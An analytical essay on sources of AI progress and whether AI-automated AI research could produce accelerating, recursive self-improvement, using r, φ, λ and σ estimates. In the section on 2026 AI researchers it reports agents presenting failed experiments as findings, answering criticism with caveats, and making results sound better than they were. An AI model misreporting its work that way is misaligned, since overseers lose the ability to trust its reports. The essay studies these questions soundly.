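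The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a check at small scale. Programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible, and publish the code for every record. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, an analysis by a member of Gundlach's team, compares these records with the original GPT-2 and finds that efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. The team's own results imply almost the same rate for models trained with about 10^18 calculations. None of the contest's innovations clearly helped more at larger scales.

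If Gundlach and colleagues are right, hardware and software can't be separated cleanly. With a budget of 10^16 calculations, their estimate of algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 is only about 20-fold. In logarithms, that is 37% of the gain at the largest scale, so the other 63% required both better algorithms and more compute. Applying those proportions to their average rate of 2.1-fold a year, and to Epoch's figures for chips and budgets, gives a rough new division:

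| Source | Share of progress |
|---|---|
| Larger budgets | 52% |
| Cheaper computing | 17% |
| Better algorithms, at any scale | 11% |
| Better algorithms that also needed more compute | 20% |

Fichte and colleagues found a similar overlap with SAT programs.

The overlap also means that measured algorithmic progress can continue when nobody invents anything. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases as developers use more compute, so comparing each year's models with an LSTM will show steady progress even if the algorithms stay the same. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs as compute increases, but it shows no growth relative to ordinary Transformers because it is always about twice as high.

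Conversely, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme model in which better algorithms stop helping once they outrun the available training compute.

### The contribution of better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by combining public model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Going from the 2019 to the 2025 text improved efficiency 12-fold, while going from the 2019 to the 2025 design improved it 3.7-fold.

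The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers could start from copies of much of the web and train a separate program to pick out the most useful pages. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains would suggest. Multiplying the separate gains gives about 44, but the 2025 text and design together were only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 versions, or 1.57-fold a year.

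Better filtering may explain only part of the 12-fold gain. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* suggests that GPT-2's developers trained it inefficiently by repeating the same text many times, and that for a fixed amount of data, better quality reduced the compute needed by a factor of perhaps two to four. Patel and Han also expect filtering to matter less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text without losing much.

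Both studies support the argument for reuse in one respect, because the text collections were public and one group's work on filtering could improve every later model, much as a library does. But Patel and Han note that most of the collections are selections from the same copies of the web. Filtering can only improve a fixed supply of text up to a point, so this source of progress will run out unless developers find or generate more text.

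Data may also explain a recent observation that scale can't. Ho writes that AI capabilities improved over the previous year even though training compute hardly grew, which should have slowed any gains that depend on larger training runs.

### What shared code does

Almost every AI developer builds on several layers of shared code. The lowest is usually NVIDIA's CUDA, which lets programmers split each calculation among a GPU's thousands of small processors. Its libraries supply kernels for common operations.

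The next layer works out how to adjust the model during training. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and multiplies its input by it. If the input is 3 and w is 2, the output is 6. If the correct answer is 10 and the error is the square of the difference, the error is 16. Calculus gives the effect of changing w:

2 × (6 − 10) × 3 = −24

Raising w by 0.01 therefore reduces the error by about 0.24. A large model has billions of parameters and many steps between input and output. Software for automatic differentiation records each step, then works backwards through the record to find the effect of every parameter on the error. This lets researchers change a model's design without rederiving the formulas for these effects by hand.

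PyTorch, a free library that Meta's researchers first released, combines automatic differentiation with arrays and fast kernels. A researcher describes a model in Python, and PyTorch runs each operation on the GPU. Its newer torch.compile feature can merge several operations into one kernel so the GPU moves less data. This partly answers Chau's objection that new designs run slowly until an engineer writes special code for them.

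Specialised kernels speed up the operations that take the most time. In a Transformer, attention compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the others, so 8,000 tokens can require 64 million comparisons. Doubling the length of the text quadruples that number. A simple program writes all the results to the GPU's main memory and reads them back, which leaves the processors idle. FlashAttention, a widely shared kernel, handles the comparisons in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory. It gives the same answer but moves much less data.

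These layers let a small program do a lot. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote nanochat, a program that contains everything needed to train a simple chatbot and talk to it. Willison reports in *nanochat* that the program has about 8,000 lines of code, most of them Python that calls PyTorch.

Developers can also share a trained model by publishing its weights, the values of its parameters. Someone who downloads them can train the model further on new examples, reusing the computing that went into training it as well as its code. In distillation, developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT model but took 3% as much compute to train.

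That is a saving of more than 30 times, but only for a level of performance that someone had already spent the compute to reach. The saving can also exaggerate algorithmic progress, because researchers usually count the compute for the small model and leave out the compute for the large one. The most capable models are also generally not available for reuse. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best model with published weights was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity skills.

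### Karpathy's case for shared infrastructure

Karpathy thinks that computing infrastructure and the software ecosystem have limited progress in deep learning for decades. His main example is the image-recognition contest that Hinton's team won in 2012 with a decades-old method. By then, thousands of engineers had made chips faster, enlarged hard drives and created CUDA. Google's image search had helped build the set of training images, and workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk had checked the labels. In Karpathy's view, the winners assembled these parts, and most of the progress came from the many small improvements that made them available.

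This agrees with LeCun and Hooker, but Karpathy's list covers chips, data and paid labour as well as code, so it doesn't show how much libraries contributed.

It also seems to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues, who attribute 72% of the gains they measured to one change, the switch to the Transformer. Patel and Han offer a way to reconcile the two, arguing that many improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible. A large run can fail because numbers inside the network grow out of control or because the chips run out of memory. An improvement that prevents such a failure may save no compute in a small experiment, but without it developers could not use the Transformer at the scale where it helps most.

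### What shared code has saved

The best available measurement of progress is the falling cost of training GPT-2. OpenAI trained the largest version in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips in a week, for about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy reported in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* that nanochat could match it in three hours for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Karpathy credits better hardware and better software, including FlashAttention and torch.compile. He adds, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that many of the latest improvements came from the code of the NanoGPT speedrun, which is an example of reuse.

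*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* breaks down an earlier part of this fall in cost, from 2019 to 2024, when Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 for $672. Cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of about 10, and a threefold reduction in the number of calculations came mostly from better data and training. The analysis attributes the remaining factor of about 2.25 to software that kept the chips busier. Between 2024 and 2026, similar improvements made the contest's training runs only about 1.1 times as fast.

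The table converts these savings into the time it takes training compute to grow by the same factor, at five times a year:

| Improvement | Gain | Equivalent growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software that uses chips better, 2019–2024 | 2.25 times | 6 months |
| The same, 2024–2026 | 1.1 times | 3 weeks |
| Distilling BERT | About 33 times | 2 years and 2 months |

By this measure, five years of work on kernels and compilers contributed about as much as six months of growth in compute. The factor of 2.25 is very uncertain, because it is what remains after estimating everything else. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how the company trained GPT-2, and the true factor could be close to 1 or several times larger than 2.25. The effect seems similarly modest in Epoch's data on 22 large models, where the share of a chip's maximum speed used in training rose by about 10% a year.

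These figures measure only how well a program uses its chips. They don't include the time PyTorch saves researchers, which is the benefit that matters most for the argument about reuse. A researcher who can test a new design in a day instead of a month will find better algorithms sooner, and the gain will count as algorithmic progress. None of the estimates separates out this effect. An experiment like the ones proposed for ordinary libraries could measure it by giving comparable research teams the same chips but software from different years.

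Shared code may also matter more for running models than for training them. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips had grown only 2.6-fold. Better software could explain some of the difference, but so could faster memory.

### Compute and shared code compared

Training compute grows much faster than the measured savings from shared code. Those savings grew by a factor of 2.25 in five years, or about 18% a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is a tenth of the growth rate of compute, and the savings have grown even more slowly since 2024.

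A few companies pay for most of the growth in leading developers' compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Shared code costs less, and the cost is spread more widely. NVIDIA pays for CUDA because it helps sell chips, and companies, universities and volunteers contribute to PyTorch.

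Money is the most obvious limit on compute. If training costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, a single run in 2030 would cost about $260 billion. At the older rate of 2.4-fold, it would cost about $40 billion. Epoch AI nevertheless expects current trends to continue through 2030.

The supply of chips could become a limit sooner. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs is growing fivefold. Those runs can keep growing at that rate only if they use an increasing share of the world's chips or last longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer could do better by waiting for improved chips and algorithms. Training runs for leading models would reach that length around 2027.

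Shared code faces a different limit, because a kernel can't run faster than the chip's maximum speed. Once a program reaches half of that maximum, better kernels can at most double its speed. This supports Chau's prediction that such gains would run out. New algorithms and new types of chip create more work for kernel writers, but that work mostly repeats the same gains on different machines.

Both kinds of progress help produce more of themselves to some extent. Better models bring in customers and investors, whose money buys more compute, but this continues only while revenue or investors' confidence keeps up with costs. Shared code helps people write more shared code, as when PyTorch's developers built on CUDA and Karpathy built on PyTorch. But the measured gains have slowed while the stock of AI software has kept growing, which suggests a φ well below 1 for this kind of code. Most of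 the fivefold yearly growth in compute comes from larger budgets, so it isn't evidence of strong feedback from reuse either.

AI systems now use compute to help improve code and hardware, and these improvements make further computing more efficient. In 2025 Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on the company's Gemini models, rewrote part of a kernel for training Gemini. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a way to simplify a circuit in one of Google's forthcoming AI chips. The gains were small, however. It would take about 160 separate improvements of 1% to equal one year's growth in training compute.

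## Whether the loop closes when AI does the research

AlphaEvolve's work on the code that trains Gemini is a small example of a plan that the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed in 1962. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he suggested that people use computers to build tools, use those tools to build better ones, and so on. He then led a team that tried this, and in 1968 he showed the results to about 1,000 computer professionals. The demonstration included the first mouse the public had seen, video conferencing, email and hypertext (the linked text that the web later used).

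### Why Engelbart's tools did not run away

Hanson used Engelbart as a test case in 2008, when he and Yudkowsky were debating whether a small group could get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone that computer tools help people make more computer tools. He correctly predicted what many of them would look like, and he had a skilled team for years. Yet the team never got far ahead of everyone else, and Hanson noted that Engelbart had not claimed it would. The outcome fits Hanson's view that improvements spread to the whole industry.

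Yudkowsky answered that the tools had never improved the people who built the next ones. He argued that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage on some problems, but it did not help with much of the work, and a mouse could not design a better mouse. He wrote that things might have gone differently if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson thought 10% was far too low for a modern office worker. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only the part of the gain that goes back into making better tools.

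Neither had measured that part, but it matters in the equation for the stock of software. Engelbart's tools added to S while L stayed the size of his team, so his progress could compound only if φ was about 1.

A program that works on itself can also run out of improvements. Yudkowsky's example was an optimising compiler, which translates other programs into machine instructions and makes them faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time it saves to look for further improvements. If each round yields a fifth of the previous gain, the total rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. He also described EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It could change its own rules of thumb, including the rules for finding new rules, and it won a championship in the war game Traveller. Then it stopped finding improvements, even with Lenat's help.

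### When software supplies the researchers

Research automation changes L. Suppose an AI company has a fixed number of chips and AI systems do all its research. If those systems find a way to halve the computing each one needs, the company can run twice as many. The number of researchers then grows in proportion to S, which here means how much an AI system achieves with a given amount of computing. A better charting library adds to the stock of software in the ordinary sense but does not increase the number of researchers.

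Putting L = kS into the equation gives

dS/dt = a · (kS)^λ · S^φ = c · S^(λ+φ)

where k is the number of AI researchers per unit of S, and c combines the constants. Dividing by S gives the growth rate, c · S^(λ+φ−1). It rises as software improves if λ + φ is above 1. For φ below 1, this is the same as saying that r is above 1, where

r = λ / (1 − φ)

This is the ratio that linked growth in the stock to growth in the workforce in the earlier example. It is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

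If φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, then with a fixed number of human programmers, each doubling of the stock takes 41% longer than the last, so growth is slower than exponential. With AI researchers, r is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, so growth accelerates. The benefit of building on old software is the same in both cases, but with AI researchers φ doesn't have to reach 1. Any value above 1 − λ, or 0.4, is enough.

The acceleration in this example is mild. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, which comes to 0.93. Software has to improve about a thousandfold, through ten doublings, before the doubling time falls by half. The next table shows how much depends on λ:

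| r | λ = 1 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 1.87 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

If the number is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Duplicated work lowers λ, which makes the change more gradual in either direction.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the two outcomes with a computer that has room for one AI researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the computer has room for two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (six, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Any number of these doublings would fit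 within eight months, so in theory progress becomes infinite by then. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

Even ordinary software can have an r above 1. The growth rates used earlier for US software spending and developers, 9.3% and about 6%, give an r of 1.5, even though φ came out well below 1. Growth did not become explosive because doubling the amount of software did not double the number of programmers.

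### Estimating r from the past

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast human research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
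| SAT problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The method can be rough. The last figure, 4, comes from dividing the 28% yearly improvement in the typical algorithm for large problems by the roughly 7% yearly growth in the number of US programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson put the most weight on image recognition, where the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements that these data miss, such as better post-training, they guessed that r was between 1 and 4. They lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is held constant.

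Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) sets out the adjustments one by one:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, as measured | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Gains from post-training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new hardware scales to exploit | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

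The range around the final figure is 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either way. Most of the adjustments are judgements, and modest changes to them move the result across the threshold. For the second row, Forethought chose to multiply by 2, which is between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. With 1.7, the final figure would be almost exactly 1.

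Newer estimates are somewhat higher but just as uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In two of the three, the 90% interval extends below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the average values, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

That calculation uses a λ of 1.40 and a φ of about zero. With that λ, doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2.6, although duplicated work should keep λ below 1. The ratio r could be right even if the separate exponents are wrong. But if λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years.

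A more serious problem, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the data come from years when compute was growing very fast, so r may include gains that depended on larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, measured in logarithms, algorithms improved only 37% as much with a small, fixed amount of compute as at the largest scale. Scaling r down in the same proportion would lower even the highest estimate from 1.9 to 0.7, which is enough to reverse the conclusion. That correction is probably too harsh, because AI companies would start with enormous amounts of compute and might find many ideas that work at that scale.

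Correcting other omissions would raise estimates of r. Most estimates leave out post-training. They also treat more capable AI systems as if there were just more of them, though a thousand average researchers may never have the idea that one exceptional researcher would.

### The first jump may matter more than r

How fast progress is when AI takes over the research is a separate question from whether it keeps accelerating. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing per task than today's systems, but Eth and Davidson warn that the first such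 systems might need far more.

Forethought's follow-up uses a more cautious definition, in which 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and each thinks 30 times as fast. If λ is 0.6 and labour and compute contribute equally, the extra systems speed up software progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, which multiply to about 15. After also considering surveys and other methods, Forethought gave a median estimate of eight times, with a range of two to 32.

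Forethought's model assumes that AI software had recently been doubling every three months, so an eightfold jump in the pace of progress would cut the doubling time to about 11 days. Feedback then speeds up progress much less than the initial jump does. With an r of 1.2 and Forethought's other median values, each further doubling takes 97% as long as the last, so the doubling time is about eight days after ten doublings. In the full model, r also falls as software nears its limits, so progress eventually slows.

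Progress can therefore be fast for a while even if it eventually slows. Eth and Davidson calculate that with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about 30-fold in less than a year. In the follow-up's simulations, software alone has about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress, measured at the recent pace, within one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten. These percentages depend on all the guesses used in the simulations, including the guess that AI could improve for another six to 16 years at the recent pace before reaching its limits.

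### Whether researchers can replace compute

The equation with L = kS assumes that more researchers are enough. In practice, researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and in this scenario compute is fixed. Better software lets them run more experiments of a given size, but experiments on the largest models may remain scarce.

Whitfill and Wu work out how much this matters. Their result depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, σ (sigma). Above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing compute, for example by designing better experiments. Below 1, they cannot, and research effort approaches a ceiling however many researchers there are. The table applies their conditions to the example with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, giving labour and compute equal weight when σ is 1:

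| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | φ needed if λ = 0.6 | Result if φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ above 1 | 0.4 | Accelerates |
| Exactly 1 | φ + λ/2 above 1 | 0.7 | Slows down |
| Below 1 | φ above 1 | 1 | Slows down |

In the last row, the growing number of AI researchers stops making a difference, so an explosion again needs φ above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If compute and researchers cannot replace each other, automation may bring a large jump in speed but no lasting acceleration.

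To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research between compute and people from 2014 to 2024. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by buying much more compute per employee, compute is replacing people. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, gave two incompatible estimates. The estimate was 2.58 when they measured compute by the total amount used for research, and −0.10 when they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but −0.10 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

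The answers conflict because the price of a calculation fell, while models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. If they wanted calculations, they were switching to the input that had become cheaper. But if they wanted full-size experiments, spending more on them as their price rose suggests that companies could not do without them.

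Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, which greatly weakens the near-zero estimate. The other estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

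The disagreement is about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But if experiments at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many, and its compute still limits the number. To escape that limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

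This question also affects Forethought's median. The follow-up lowers r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, to allow for fixed compute, on the grounds that the number of full-size experiments was not growing anyway. If growing compute had contributed as much to past progress as the growing number of researchers, the follow-up should have halved r at that step, and the final figure would be about 0.8.

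Training takes time as well as compute. A leading model can take three months or more to train, so AI systems doing research could wait months for their successors. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut training time to a third and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Companies can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, although nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

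### What AI researchers could do in 2026

All these models assume AI systems that can do the whole job. By late 2026, AI did a large part of it. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If people had spent no time on that 26%, they could have done the rest at most 1.35 times as fast, by the arithmetic Brooks applied to programming.

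The remaining work seems to include most of the judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the two papers' original authors, grading the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

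The agents' logs show that they tested good hypotheses on tiny or artificial data sets, then presented the failures as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats. The agents spent less than half of their budget for running the model, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped.

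Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all the failures on one of the questions.

Epoch AI's test needed no human grader. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents also made their results sound better than they were in their reports. The test covered only one method, and agents might do better on others.

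Agents do much better when they can measure their progress as they work. Kirgis and colleagues report that in one experiment by Prime Intellect, an AI developer, agents beat the human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. In a later round, Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access, partly because earlier agents might have relied too much on other people's solutions. The newer models differed greatly in how well they chose and interpreted experiments, but none produced a fundamentally new method. Their best results combined ideas similar to those in the literature, much as programmers combine existing libraries.

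Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found the same split at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model can complete it half the time. On mostly software tasks, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

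These tests examine the assumption that better software yields more researchers, without measuring φ or r. They support the assumption much more strongly for engineering than for choosing what to study. If people still have to supply the judgement, human work limits progress as compute does when σ is below 1. This limit may not last long, because the models are improving quickly. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' main experiment ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models had overtaken by the end of the year.

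### Evidence from inside a laboratory

METR also studied the effect on a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to three times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no strong diminishing returns so far.

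This is the best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but it does not show that r is above 1. Research speeds up whenever AI takes over more of the work, even if progress would fade once AI did all of it. Anthropic was also buying far more compute, so the company was not a closed loop.

The figure would be better evidence about substitution if outsiders knew how much AI labour went into it. With λ at 0.6 and no shortage of compute, doubling the pace takes about three times as much research labour. If compute is fixed and counts equally with labour, it takes ten times as much. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which could help distinguish these cases.

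The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 sharply shortened the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Everyone who wrote it now expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast adds little independent support to findings like METR's. It also predicts when AI will be able to do the research, rather than what r will be afterwards.

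A closed loop also requires that each improved system be better at making the next improvement. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese introduction to recursive self-improvement, found no public evidence of this as of September. The closest case it describes is AIDE², a system that improves the tools and instructions of an automated research agent. AIDE² ran for eight days without supervision and produced seven successive improvements, which also helped on tasks it had not seen. But nobody had shown that the seventh version was better than the first at designing further improvements.

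### An experiment that could decide

AI agents make it possible to measure these quantities directly, because an experimenter can copy them. Suppose researchers ask a team of ten agents to reduce the compute needed to train a small model to a set level of accuracy. They then give the same task to a thousand agents with the same total compute for experiments. If λ is 0.6 and labour and compute start with equal weight, the larger team's pace depends on how well agents can replace compute:

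| Agents can replace compute | Pace with 100 times as many agents |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 10.5 times as fast |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 4 times as fast |
| Not at all | No faster |

Researchers could measure λ by raising the number of agents and the compute together. If λ is 0.6, a hundredfold increase in both should make progress 16 times as fast. They could measure φ by having other teams of the same size start from software that is already twice as efficient and run the same number of experiments. Doubling its efficiency again should take these teams 41% longer if φ is 0.5 and 19% longer if it is 0.75.

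The researchers would then let the agents use their own improvements and repeat the test with the new version, which is the step missing from the AIDE² results. The agents would need a model trained before the relevant methods became public, so that they couldn't recall the answers. Someone would also have to try the best improvements in a full-size training run. If improvements found in small experiments still worked at that scale, Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of substitution would be more reliable. If most of them failed, compute would still limit progress, however many AI researchers a company could run.
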